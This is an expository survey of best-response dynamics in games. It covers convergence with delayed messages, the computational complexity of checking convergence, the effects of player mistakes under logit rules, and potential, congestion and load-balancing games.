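Engelberg and colleagues ask whether any other games converge in their delayed-message model, where messages arrive in order. They assume unique best responses and give a complete answer in two cases. If there are only two players, or if every player has only two strategies, convergence is guaranteed exactly when the game is dominance-solvable. They call a strategy dominated if it is never a best response, which is broader than the usual meaning, and their dominance-solvable games are called NBR-solvable in the 2011 framework.

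Suppose there are two players and elimination stops with more than one strategy left for some player. Each surviving strategy is the best response to some surviving strategy of the opponent, and each strategy has only one best response. Both players must therefore have the same number of surviving strategies, say *m*, and each player's best responses match the opponent's surviving strategies one-to-one with their own. If both players always move together, no two surviving profiles lead to the same next profile. An equilibrium leads to itself, so no other surviving profile can lead to it. There are $m^2$ surviving profiles and at most *m* equilibria, and play that starts at any of the other surviving profiles never reaches an equilibrium, even if no messages are delayed.

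The four-player example shows that it can be needed with many players and two strategies each. For every unsolvable game of this kind, Engelberg and colleagues build a schedule under which play never settles. Play never settles in a game with no equilibrium, and by the theorem above it can fail to settle in a game with two. That leaves games with one equilibrium, which we can label as everyone playing 1. We can also assume that nobody has a never-best-response, since such strategies disappear whatever the schedule.

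Engelberg and colleagues start with every player on 0 and let the players take turns. If the players never reach the equilibrium, the proof is finished. If they do, each player makes a last switch from 0 to 1, and the proof numbers the players in the order of these last switches. It then replays the same moves, but stops giving a player turns after its last switch and controls which messages reach it.

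When player 1 stops, every other player still has to switch at least once more, so each will play 0 at some time and 1 at another. By choosing when each of them reports to player 1, the scheduler can show player 1 any combination of their actions. It chooses one to which 0 is the best response, which exists because 0 is not an NBR. It does the same for player 2 with the actions of players 3, 4 and so on, and continues down the list.

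Once everyone is playing 1, player 1 gets a turn and switches to 0 because its information about the others is outdated. It reports the switch to the players that need to see it playing 0. Player 2 now has all the reports it needs to switch to 0, so it switches, then player 3 does, and so on until everyone is back on 0. All players then report their actions to each other, and the cycle can start again.

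### How hard it is to check a game

A designer wants to know whether a particular game converges from every starting point under every fair schedule. This can be hard to determine, and how hard depends on the model in unexpected ways.

With visible actions and a fixed number of players, a computer can list all the profiles and look for a cycle in which everyone gets a turn. This becomes impractical with many players, since 100 players with two strategies each have $2^{100}$ profiles. If small circuits describe the players' rules, deciding whether the game converges is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If a standard conjecture about computation holds, some convergent games also have no short proof that they converge.

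The proof by Jaggard and colleagues turns a computer with limited memory into a game, with one player for each memory cell and one for the processor. The processor's strategy names a cell and the symbol to write there. That cell copies the symbol, and every other cell keeps its current one. The processor goes on to the next instruction only after the cell has changed. A player who moves at the wrong time repeats its current choice, so no schedule can disrupt the calculation. Play settles from every starting state if and only if the computer halts from every starting state.

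Each memory cell's next move in this game depends on its own current strategy, which isn't true of players with unique best responses. Engelberg and colleagues removed this dependence by converting such systems into ordinary best-response dynamics without changing whether they converge. Dolev and colleagues later showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete if everyone must move within any given number of steps, and even if all players always move together, so that the schedule is known exactly.

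When payoffs are private, the players also have to exchange information before anyone can check the game. Jaggard and colleagues prove that, with visible actions and two strategies per player, the number of bits exchanged must grow in proportion to $2^n$, which is about as many as it takes to write out one player's best responses in full.

The proof uses a standard problem in which two people each hold a set of items and want to know whether the sets overlap. In the worst case, they must exchange about as many bits as there are items. The game works like the four-player example. Players 1 and 2 hold the sets, and the other players' choices select one item at a time. Players 1 and 2 can both switch on at the same time only if the item is in both sets, and play can go on forever only if they do so repeatedly. In the example, player 1's set contains only the combination (on, off) and player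 2's only (off, on), so the sets do not overlap and play settles. If player 2 also responded to (on, off), the game could cycle with visible actions.

This convergence check is much easier when messages can be delayed. If each player has two strategies and unique best responses, the game converges under delays exactly when it is NBR-solvable, and each player can tell from its own payoffs which of its strategies are NBRs. The players can therefore run the check by announcing the strategies they discard, which takes at most one announcement per strategy. If only a few neighbours' choices matter to each player, a computer can also run the elimination quickly. Engelberg and colleagues conclude that one can efficiently test whether a clockless circuit settles under all possible delays, as long as each gate has a limited number of inputs.

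This test does not extend to games with more strategies. Engelberg and colleagues prove that when each player has five strategies, checking convergence under delays again takes an exponential number of bits, even if best responses are unique. The players could still check NBR-solvability with far fewer bits by announcing the strategies they discard, so some of these games must converge under delays even though they are not NBR-solvable.

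### Messages as memory

In general, the problem is much harder when messages can be delayed. Engelberg and colleagues prove that it is undecidable with eleven players, so no program can give the right answer for every game, however long it runs. If actions were visible, a program could search the finite list of profiles for those eleven players. With delays, a complete description of the situation must also include the messages in transit, and there can be any number of them.

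Delayed messages can serve as memory. A player who sends a series of announcements to a slow recipient has in effect stored a string of symbols, which the recipient reads in order. A simple machine with one unlimited queue can do any calculation that a computer can. If the players' best responses imitate the machine's instructions and one channel acts as its queue, determining whether play always settles is equivalent to determining whether the machine always halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer such questions in general.

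The machine must run correctly under an arbitrary schedule, even though messages may arrive too early or too late. A component called the Increment Game handles this. A leader counts upwards and starts again from 0 after reaching a fixed number. The other players copy the count and signal whether they can see anyone who has fallen behind. Each player also has a "halt" strategy, which is the only best response when the player sees an impossible combination of counts or sees someone else halting. Any schedule that delivers messages in the wrong order therefore makes everybody halt, and play settles. Play can continue forever only under schedules that keep the count in order, so the count works as a clock. The full construction uses two of these games, one to write symbols into the queue and one to read them out.

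A best-response process may also start in any state, including one that no proper calculation would produce. Engelberg and colleagues handle this by having the machine record its whole calculation and check that record after every step. If the check fails, the machine halts.

In the Increment Game, halting is always a best response, and counting is equally good when the count is in order. The proof therefore depends on ties, so it does not show that the problem is undecidable when best responses are unique. Engelberg and colleagues give an efficient test for two-player games that works even with ties.

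### Can fail and will fail

These negative results all concern the worst schedule, and a game that can fail may rarely do so. For example, suppose the alarm game has ten players, one alarm is sounding, and each player moves at each step with probability one half. The chance that exactly one alarm is sounding after the next step is about 1%. Otherwise, play is at an equilibrium or certain to reach one.

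The worst schedule may also require extremely long delays. Jaggard and colleagues construct games with a single equilibrium that always settle if every player moves at least once in every *r* steps, but can fail to settle if the limit is *r* + 1. In these games, *r* grows in proportion to $2^n$, where *n* is the number of players. With 50 players, a failure would probably require someone to wait longer than any real system runs.

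A random delay quickly ended the cycle for two radio devices, but random timing does not always work. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) studies the same coordination game on large networks, where each player wants to match as many neighbours as possible. Suppose the players form two equal groups, and each player's neighbours are all the members of the other group. If two thirds of the first group are on A and two thirds of the second are on B, everyone in the first group wants B and everyone in the second wants A.

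If each player moves with probability one half, about half of the first group's A players switch to B, leaving about one third of the group on A and two thirds on B. The second group changes in the opposite direction, so the two groups swap proportions and each player again wants to match the channel that the other group is leaving. Chance will eventually break this cycle, but in a large network the fractions stay very close to their averages, and the expected time to settle grows exponentially with the number of players.

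The remedy is to move less often. Penna and Viennot prove that the expected time grows only polynomially if each player moves with probability slightly below 1/d, where d is the largest number of neighbours any player has. Few neighbours then move at the same moment, so most moves have the effect the mover expected.

In some games, even the best timing rarely leads to an equilibrium. Jaggard and colleagues describe a game with *n* players, three strategies each and two equilibria, in which play can reach an equilibrium from only $4n + 2$ of the $3^n$ starting profiles. With ten players, that is 42 out of 59,049. From any other start, play never settles under any fair schedule. It is hard, too, to tell such games from those in which only a contrived schedule prevents convergence. Engelberg and colleagues prove that, with visible actions, deciding whether random timing leads to an equilibrium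 with certainty is also PSPACE-complete.

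## What happens when players make mistakes

An NBR-solvable game converges under every fair schedule, even when information arrives late, provided that each player responds correctly to the information it has. In practice, a router may run faulty software, or a device may misidentify the channel its neighbour is using. Ferraioli and Penna studied how many such mistakes a best-response mechanism can tolerate and found that the answer depends heavily on the schedule.

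### Measuring mistakes

A response rule is *p-imperfect* if a player who gets a turn fails to best-respond with probability at most *p*. The mistakes can otherwise take any form and may depend on the whole history of play.

As before, *R* is the number of steps within which every player gets a turn, at least with high probability. The maximum number of players who can move in one step, which Ferraioli and Penna call $\eta$, also matters. It is 1 under a rotation and *n* if all *n* players always move together.

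The simplest imperfect rule is to best-respond most of the time and otherwise pick a strategy at random. *Dynamics in congestion games* (2017) reports that results based on such rules drew criticism for being extremely sensitive to the assumed kind of error. Lawrence Blume responded with the *logit rule*, which makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Player $i$ chooses strategy $s_i$ with probability

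$$\frac{e^{\beta u_i(s_i, s_{-i})}}{\sum_{s'_i} e^{\beta u_i(s'_i, s_{-i})}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the player chooses uniformly at random, and when $\beta$ is large, the player almost always best-responds. With two strategies and $\beta = 2$, a player picks the worse strategy about 12% of the time if it lowers the player's payoff by 1, and about 1.8% of the time if it lowers it by 2.

Unreliable links can have the same effect as a lower $\beta$. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies coordination games in which each message about a neighbour's choice is reversed with some probability $q$. If players average over many messages before each move, they behave exactly as if $\beta$ were multiplied by $1 - 2q$. With 10% of messages reversed, a $\beta$ of 2 becomes 1.6, and the 12% error rate rises to 17%. If players react to a single message,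 the formula is approximate and holds only when $\beta$ is small.

A mistake can also move players away from the equilibrium after they reach it, so the useful measure of convergence is the probability that they are at the equilibrium at a given step.

### One error in a chain

In the four-player chain from the section on elimination, each player wants to play 1 if everyone ahead of it does, and 0 otherwise. Ferraioli and Penna use the same game with *n* players and a schedule designed to spread errors. The schedule for one player is 1. They add each new player by repeating the existing sequence and replacing the last entry of the copy with that player, which gives 12, then 1213, then 12131214. With *n* players the sequence has $2^{n-1}$ turns, and the last player moves only once, at the end. The sequence then repeats.

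Suppose four players are at the equilibrium and player 1 makes a single mistake on its first turn:

| Turn | Who moves | Players 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | Player 1, by mistake | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Player 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 7 | Player 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
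| 8 | Player 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Player 1 corrects itself on turn 3, but player 2 has already reacted. Between any two turns of the same player, this schedule gives a turn to someone further down the chain, who sees the 0 and switches to 0 too. Player 4 doesn't move again until turn 16, so one mistake keeps play away from the equilibrium for fifteen turns.

A mistake on any other turn of the cycle also reaches the last player. That player therefore ends a cycle on 1 only if nobody made a mistake in the whole cycle, which has probability

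$$(1-p)^{2^{n-1}} \leq \frac{1}{1 + p\,2^{n-1}}.$$

This assumes that players almost never make the opposite mistake, playing 1 behind a 0, which would stop the error from spreading. Under the logit rule, this holds if wrongly playing 1 lowers a player's payoff far more than wrongly playing 0 does.

To bring the right-hand side of the inequality down to a target $\delta$, Ferraioli and Penna set $p = (1-\delta)/(\delta\, 2^{n-1})$. With 21 players and a target of 0.1, this is $9/1{,}048{,}576$, or about 0.0000086. Each player makes a mistake less than once in 100,000 turns, but the chance of being at the equilibrium at any step after the first cycle is below 10%. The inequality is loose, and the actual chance is about 1 in 8,000. An error rate about a quarter as large would still bring the chance down to 10%.

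Ferraioli and Penna say their result shows that play has probably never been at the equilibrium up to that point. But their proof covers only each step separately, and the stronger claim can't hold indefinitely, because a cycle without errors eventually occurs and puts everyone on 1.

The same players with the same error rate are almost always at the equilibrium if they take turns in a fixed rotation from player 1 to player 21. The next pass repairs any mistake, so play is away from the equilibrium only if somebody has made a mistake in the last 41 turns, which is true less than 0.04% of the time.

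The chain can also occur in Internet routing. Suppose each router can send traffic either to the previous router in a line or to a provider that they all share. It ranks the route down the line first if every router on the line uses it, and otherwise ranks the shared provider first. Ferraioli and Penna assign customers and providers so that this network meets the Gao–Rexford conditions, which guarantee that BGP settles when routers make no mistakes. Their update schedule keeps the network away from the stable routes even when mistakes are very rare. However, with 21 routers in the line, the first would have to update 524,288 times for each update of the last. The example shows that the Gao–Rexford conditions alone don't protect BGP from mistakes, but it isn't evidence that real networks fail this way.

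### How rare is rare enough

The positive result extends the round-by-round convergence proof. Suppose play is in $G_k$, the game that remains after $k$ elimination steps. If every player is sure of a turn within *R* steps, play reaches $G_{k+1}$ in that time unless somebody makes a mistake. At most $\eta R$ moves take place in the window, so the chance of a mistake is at most $\eta R p$. If the shortest elimination sequence has $\ell$ steps, then after $R\ell$ time steps the players are at the equilibrium with probability at least

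$$1 - \eta R \ell p.$$

Under a random schedule, a player may also miss its turn. Longer windows make this unlikely, at the cost of a logarithmic factor. The general theorem says that play reaches the equilibrium with probability at least $1 - \delta$ in a number of steps proportional to $R\ell\log\ell$, as long as

$$p \leq \frac{c}{\eta R \ell \log \ell},$$

where $c$ depends on $\delta$. Here is what the simpler bound gives for the 21-player chain with a target of 90%:

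| Schedule | *R* | Players per step | Error rate allowed | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 21 | 1 | 0.00023 | 441 |
| All at once | 1 | 21 | 0.00023 | 21 |
| Ferraioli and Penna's | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.0000000045 | 22 million |

When players make mistakes, long rounds can prevent convergence altogether, because each extra turn is another chance for a mistake. Without mistakes, a slow schedule only delays convergence. The bound is conservative, though. Under Ferraioli and Penna's schedule, everyone is on 1 at the end of 90% of cycles even with one mistake in ten million turns, which is about 22 times the rate in the table.

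Once play reaches the equilibrium, it leaves within the next *t* steps with probability at most $\eta p t$. Under rotation with an error rate of 0.00023, it therefore stays there for 100 steps with probability at least 97%. This bound matters for protocols that stop when nobody has changed strategy for a while, because play needs to stay at the equilibrium only until then.

### Profiting from someone else's mistakes

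Mistakes can also give other players a reason to disobey. Ferraioli and Penna show this with the two-player game from the section on incentives, here with 9 in place of 10:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 11, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 9 |

Without mistakes, player 2 can't profit from staying on the right. Now suppose both players follow the logit rule with $\beta = 2$, and one randomly chosen player moves at each step.

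This game has a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever player switches. Its values are 11 at (top, left), 10 at (top, right), 0 at (bottom, left) and 9 at (bottom, right). Blume showed that logit play in such games visits each profile in proportion to $e^{\beta\Phi}$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. In the long run, play is at (top, left) 86.7% of the time, at (top, right) 11.7% and at (bottom, right) 1.6%. It is almost never at (bottom, left). Player 2 therefore earns an average of

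$$0.867 \times 1 + 0.016 \times 9 \approx 1.01.$$

If player 2 always plays right instead, player 1 gains only 1 by choosing top, so it mistakenly plays bottom 11.9% of the time. Player 2 then earns $0.119 \times 9 \approx 1.07$, which is more than it gets by obeying.

Player 1 rarely plays bottom when player 2 plays left, because that mistake lowers player 1's payoff by 11. If player 2 keeps playing right, player 1 loses much less from the mistake and so makes it more often. Player 2 gains only 0.06 this way, while player 1's average payoff falls from about 9.7 to 0.9.

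Let *c* stand for the 9 in the table and $c + 2$ for the 11. Holding right gives a higher payoff than obeying if $c > 1 + e^\beta$, which is about 8.4 when $\beta = 2$. Since the error rate is $1/(1 + e^\beta)$, the condition is that *c* times the error rate is above 1. So for any error rate above zero, a large enough *c* gives a game with a clear outcome in which a player gains by disobeying.

### Clear outcomes with a margin

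Ferraioli and Penna restore incentive compatibility by adding a margin to the clear-outcome condition. As before, $G_k$ is the game that remains when player $i$ first has to discard a strategy. They assume that payoffs are never negative, that mistakes are rare enough for the convergence theorem to apply, and that the protocol runs long enough.

If $i$ obeys, play is at the equilibrium $s^*$ with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, so $i$ can expect at least $(1 - 2\delta)\,u_i(s^*)$. If $i$ disobeys, the others still keep play inside $G_k$ with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. Let $M$ be $i$'s highest payoff anywhere in the game, and $m$ its highest payoff in $G_k$ away from the equilibrium. By keeping play away from the equilibrium, $i$ can then expect at most $2\delta M + m$. Obeying is at least as good if

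$$u_i(s^*) \geq \frac{2\delta M + m}{1 - 2\delta}.$$

Ferraioli and Penna's formula doesn't explicitly exclude the equilibrium from $m$, but it must be excluded, because otherwise no positive payoffs could satisfy the condition. Excluding it leaves a small gap, because a player might gain by ignoring the others' brief mistakes and so spending more time at the equilibrium than an obedient player would. By the same reasoning, no deviation in a game with a clear outcome can gain more than $2\delta(M + u_i(s^*))$, even without the margin.

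For player 2 in the game above, $u_2(s^*) = 1$, $M = 9$ and $m = 0$. The condition holds if $\delta$ is at most 0.05, so play has to be at the equilibrium at least 90% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, play is at the equilibrium only 86.7% of the time. A larger payoff at (bottom, right) would require a lower error rate. As mistakes disappear, $\delta$ can shrink to zero, and the requirement becomes $u_i(s^*) \geq m$, the ordinary clear-outcome condition.

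### When elimination stops early

If elimination stops at a smaller game with several profiles, players still spend most of their time in that game when mistakes are rare. Ferraioli and Penna compare actual play with a hypothetical version that never leaves the smaller game. If both start in the smaller game, the probability of any event after *t* steps differs between them by at most $\eta p t$.

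If the players reach an equilibrium within $\tau$ steps in the imaginary version, then in the full game they reach one with high probability after about $R\ell\log\ell + \tau$ steps. They enter the smaller game in roughly the first $R\ell\log\ell$ steps and reach the equilibrium in the next $\tau$. Mistakes must be rare enough during both periods, so *p* must also be small compared with $1/(\eta\tau)$. The same result covers other events, such as entering a cycle.

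Their example has two radio transmitters that each choose an energy of 0, 1, 2 or 3. A transmission succeeds only if its energy is higher than the other's. Suppose success adds 1.4 to a player's payoff and each unit of energy subtracts 1. Energies 2 and 3 then always give a negative payoff, so both players discard them. In the smaller game that remains, each player's best response is to transmit at energy 1 if the other is silent and to stay silent otherwise, so the two equilibria each have one player transmitting. Under the logit rule with $\beta = 10$, play in the smaller game is at one of these equilibria 99% of the time. The full game behaves similarly because players rarely choose energy 2 or 3.

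The reduction is useful only if someone can analyse the smaller game. If success is worth 3 and energies go up to 4, elimination removes only energy 4, and the remaining game has no pure equilibrium. Ferraioli and Penna claimed in a 2013 version of their paper that the method also worked for a game based on PageRank, Google's measure of a web page's importance. They later withdrew the claim because the smaller game turned out to be hard to analyse.

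### Older models of mistakes

Economists studied persistent mistakes long before the 2011 framework. The two classic models come from Mailath, Kandori and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). In both, players occasionally choose at random. In Ferraioli and Penna's versions, all players update together in the Mailath, Kandori and Rob model, and one random player updates at a time in Young's. Young's players also have incomplete information about others' past choices.

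These economists mainly wanted to know which equilibrium emerges when a game has several. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) explains their method. They kept the population finite and the error rate above zero, calculated the share of time play spends at each profile in the long run, and only then let the error rate shrink to zero. A profile whose share remains positive in the limit is *stochastically stable*.

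For example, suppose ten players choose between A and B. A pays 4 times the fraction of players on A, and B always pays 3, so A is better only if more than 75% of the players choose it. If everyone is on A, three simultaneous mistakes make B better for everyone, but it takes eight to move everyone from B to A. Suppose all ten players update together, and each chooses at random 1% of the time. They take about 67,000 steps on average to leave A, but more than $10^{16}$ to leave B. As mistakes become rarer, the ratio between these times grows without limit, so only B is stochastically stable, even though everyone would earn more on A.

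B is the *risk-dominant* strategy, the better choice for a player who thinks an opponent is equally likely to play either strategy. According to *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, the model of Mailath and colleagues selects the risk-dominant strategy, but a variant in which each player meets one random opponent per step selects the other strategy.

Even when an equilibrium is stochastically stable, mistakes may have to be very rare for players to spend most of their time there. In the 21-player chain, the equilibrium is stochastically stable even under Ferraioli and Penna's schedule, because $(1-p)^{2^{20}}$ approaches 1 as *p* approaches zero. But the players are usually away from it even when they make only one mistake in 100,000 turns.

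In the limit too, changing who moves can change which equilibrium the logit rule selects. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) characterises the stochastically stable profiles under this rule for any random choice of who moves. *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) gives a result that holds whenever each player has some chance of being the only one to move. If, from every profile, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching alone, then only strict equilibria are stochastically stable. Every NBR-solvable game meets this condition if elimination doesn't rely on tie-breaking, so in the limit logit play is almost always at the game's equilibrium.

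With any error rate above zero, though, logit players keep returning to every profile, including very bad ones. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, avoid this by letting players choose at random only among strategies whose payoffs are close to the best. Singh and Brown study two players who share an objective, scaled so that its highest value is 1. Each player's payoff is the amount that player adds to the objective, which is smaller when the other player contributes more. If players accept any strategy within 0.1 of the best payoff, they eventually stop visiting profiles worth less than 0.35 and keep returning to at least one profile worth more than 0.6.

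## Games with a potential, games with cycles and typical games

Elimination cannot solve the coordination game, but the two radio devices still settle if they take turns. Players who take turns also settle in many other games that elimination cannot solve, often because those games have a potential.

### Why turn-taking stops

A *potential game* has a single function $\Phi$ of the strategy profile that rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by switching. The potential is *exact* if it always changes by the same amount as the mover's payoff:

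$$\Phi(s'_i, s_{-i}) - \Phi(s_i, s_{-i}) = u_i(s'_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

For the radio devices, $\Phi$ is 1 when the channels match and 0 when they differ.

Suppose players move one at a time and switch only when they gain. Every switch raises $\Phi$, so play never returns to an earlier profile, and in a finite game the switching must stop. If everyone who wants to switch eventually gets a turn, it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium. With an exact potential, play still converges when players break ties by fixed orderings. A switch between equally good strategies leaves $\Phi$ unchanged and moves the player up its own ordering, so a series of such switches must also end.

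The proof works for any improvement, not only for best responses. In the solvable three-by-three game from the section on elimination, lesser improvements formed a cycle, so that game has no potential. The coordination game has a potential but is not solvable.

### Rosenthal's congestion games

Robert Rosenthal described the best-known potential games in 1973. In a *congestion game*, each strategy is a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Each player wants the total cost of its own resources to be low. If $n_e$ players use resource $e$, and $d_e(k)$ is its cost to each user when there are $k$ users, Rosenthal's function is

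$$R(s) = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n_e} d_e(k).$$

When a player leaves resource $e$, the inner sum for $e$ loses its last term, $d_e(n_e)$, which was the player's cost there. When a player joins $e$, the sum gains $d_e(n_e+1)$, which is the player's new cost there. $R$ therefore changes by the same amount as the mover's total cost, so $-R$ is an exact potential.

Suppose three drivers choose between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge takes 10 minutes for each driver on it, and the ring road takes 12 minutes plus 3 for each driver on it. All three start on the bridge and take turns:

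| Drivers on bridge | Drivers on ring road | Minutes on bridge | Minutes on ring road | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 30 | | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 + 15 + 18 = 43 |

The first driver to leave saves 15 minutes and the second saves 2, and $R$ falls by the same amount each time. Nobody then wants to switch, because switching would raise the bridge driver's time from 10 minutes to 21 and a ring-road driver's from 18 to 20.

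The proof fails when drivers move together, because each calculates the time saved as if the others were not moving. When all three are on the bridge, each expects the ring road to take 15 minutes. All three switch, and it takes 21. Each then expects the empty bridge to take 10 minutes, so they all return, and the cycle repeats forever. $R$ falls from 60 to 54 and then rises back to 60, although every driver expected to save time on both moves.

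### Two players who move together

When the players in a two-player potential game with unique best responses move simultaneously, their choices form two turn-taking sequences. Player 1 responds to player 2's last choice, which was a response to player 1's choice before that, so player 1's choices at even steps and player 2's at odd steps form one sequence, and the remaining choices form the other. Each sequence settles at an equilibrium. If both settle at the same one, play converges. If they settle at different ones, $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$, the players alternate forever between $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, as the radio devices do.

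*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that the second case is the usual one when two players have many strategies and a random potential. With enough strategies, play reaches such a cycle within 16 steps with a probability of at least 99%. The large number of equilibria helps to explain this. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) shows that a random game in which two players have $m$ strategies each and share the same payoffs has $m^2/(2m-1)$ equilibria on average. There are about 50 when $m$ is 100, so the two sequences seldom reach the same one.

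With three or more players, simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues gave the opposite result. The probability that simultaneous best-responding reached an equilibrium approached 1 as the number of strategies grew. Nobody has yet proved this, and it applies only to random potentials. Particular games can still cycle, as in the example of the three drivers.

### How long stopping can take

The potential argument gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes. With 50 players and two strategies each, there are about $10^{15}$ profiles, and the proof allows play to pass through a large share of them before it stops. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) reports that some congestion games have starting profiles from which play may need exponentially many steps, regardless of the order in which players move.

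The complexity class PLS, short for polynomial local search, helps to show whether a cleverer method could avoid a long sequence of improving moves. A problem in PLS asks for a solution that has no better neighbour. There must be fast ways to find a starting solution, calculate a solution's value, and find a better neighbour if one exists. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) explains that in congestion games the solutions are strategy profiles, Rosenthal's function gives their value, and neighbouring profiles differ in one player's strategy.

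Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PLS, which most computer scientists think unlikely. The result applies even to a central computer that knows all the costs. However, when all players travel between the same two points of a network, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

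Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't make the search easier in general. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking showed that it is also PLS-complete to find a profile in which no player can reduce its cost by more than a given factor. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) compares ordinary improvement with a version that stops only at more robust "perfect" equilibria, which remain stable when other players make very rare mistakes. The second version has fewer places to stop, but each version can be exponentially faster than the other.

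Play stops quickly when each strategy uses a single resource. With $m$ resources and $n$ players, there are at most $mn$ different costs $d_e(k)$. Replacing each cost by its rank among them doesn't change play, because players only compare the costs of single resources. $R$ is then a sum of $n$ ranks, so it is at most $mn^2$, and every switch lowers it by at least 1. Play therefore stops within $mn^2$ switches. This argument doesn't work for strategies that use several resources, because adding up ranks can reverse a comparison between total costs.

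*Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) notes that convergence is also polynomial when each player's options form a matroid, for example when a player may pick any five resources. It leaves open how hard it is to find an equilibrium when strategies use at most two resources but don't form a matroid.

Slow convergence seems to be rare in potential games without special structure. *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (Feldman, Snappir and Tamir, 2017) cites an analysis of random potential games with $n$ players and at most $a$ strategies each. In the worst case, convergence takes $na^{n-1}$ steps, which is about ten million for 20 players with two strategies each. On average, the whole computation, including the search for best responses, takes time proportional to $an$.

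### Scheduling jobs on machines

The order of moves can determine whether convergence is fast. Suppose each job is a player that chooses one of several identical machines and tries to keep the total length of the jobs on its machine small. Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour showed in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing* that the number of steps can be exponential when jobs move in an arbitrary order. If the longest job that can improve by moving always goes first, $n$ jobs need at most $n$ steps.

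Each job moves at most once because a satisfied job stays satisfied when only shorter or equally long jobs move. A job always moves to the least loaded machine, say with load $L$, and its move never lowers the smallest load. If a job of length $w$ joins a job at least as long there, the machine's load becomes $L + w$. The job already there would gain nothing by leaving, since its new machine would have a load of at least $L$ plus that job's own length.

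Feldman and Tamir's *Convergence of Best-Response Dynamics in Games with Conflicting Congestion Effects* adds a fee $B$ for using a machine, which its jobs share equally. With identical jobs of length 1, a job on a machine with $x$ jobs has cost $x + B/x$. If $B$ is 100, this cost is lowest at 10 jobs, and on a machine with fewer, each job's cost initially falls as others join. The game still has a potential, but for a fixed fee the number of steps can now grow like $n \log n$, though it never exceeds $n^2$. About $3n/2$ steps are enough if each move is made by the highest-cost job among those that can gain by moving. For 100 jobs, this order guarantees convergence within 147 steps, compared with 10,000 for an arbitrary order. If jobs have different lengths and share the fee in proportion to them, best-responding may never converge.

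Random moves with well-chosen probabilities can converge even faster than turn-taking. In Even-Dar and Mansour's *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, $n$ identical users share $m$ links, and all users on overloaded links may move at once. Each moves at random, with probabilities that balance the expected loads. The expected number of stages is proportional to $\log\log n + \log m$, which barely grows with the number of users.

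When players can choose any amount as their strategy, play may approach an equilibrium without ever reaching it. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) studies players who contribute less when their neighbours contribute more. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks exponentially, but the rate can be arbitrarily slow when the neighbours' influence is close to the level at which the equilibrium becomes unstable. Far from equilibrium, a player who has contributed nothing may start contributing late in the process and disturb the others' contributions.

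### Cycles with a way out

Most games have no potential, and best responses in them can form cycles. A game is *weakly acyclic* if every profile can reach a pure Nash equilibrium through some sequence of best responses, made by one player at a time. Every potential game and every NBR-solvable game is weakly acyclic.

*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* gives a routing example with three nodes and a destination $d$. The nodes accept only these routes:

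| Node | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132d | 1d | 13d |
| 2 | 213d | 2d | 21d |
| 3 | 321d | 3d | 32d |

The only equilibrium is for all three to route directly. But suppose node 3 is currently routing through node 2:

| Move | Routes afterwards | Who wants to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1d, 2d, 32d | 1 and 3 |
| Node 1 | 132d, 2d, 32d | 3 |
| Node 3 | 13d, 2d, 3d | 1 and 2 |
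| Node 2 | 13d, 213d, 3d | 1 |
| Node 1 | 1d, 21d, 3d | 2 and 3 |
| Node 3 | 1d, 21d, 321d | 2 |
| Node 2 | 1d, 2d, 32d | 1 and 3 |

If the nodes take turns in the order 1, 3, 2, this cycle never ends. But whenever two nodes want to switch, one of them would bring the network to equilibrium by returning to its direct route. At the start, node 3 would do this if it moved before node 1. If each turn goes to a random node, the cycle has a one-half chance of ending each time two nodes want to switch, and the network settles after six turns on average. The order 1, 2, 3 also reaches equilibrium, in four turns.

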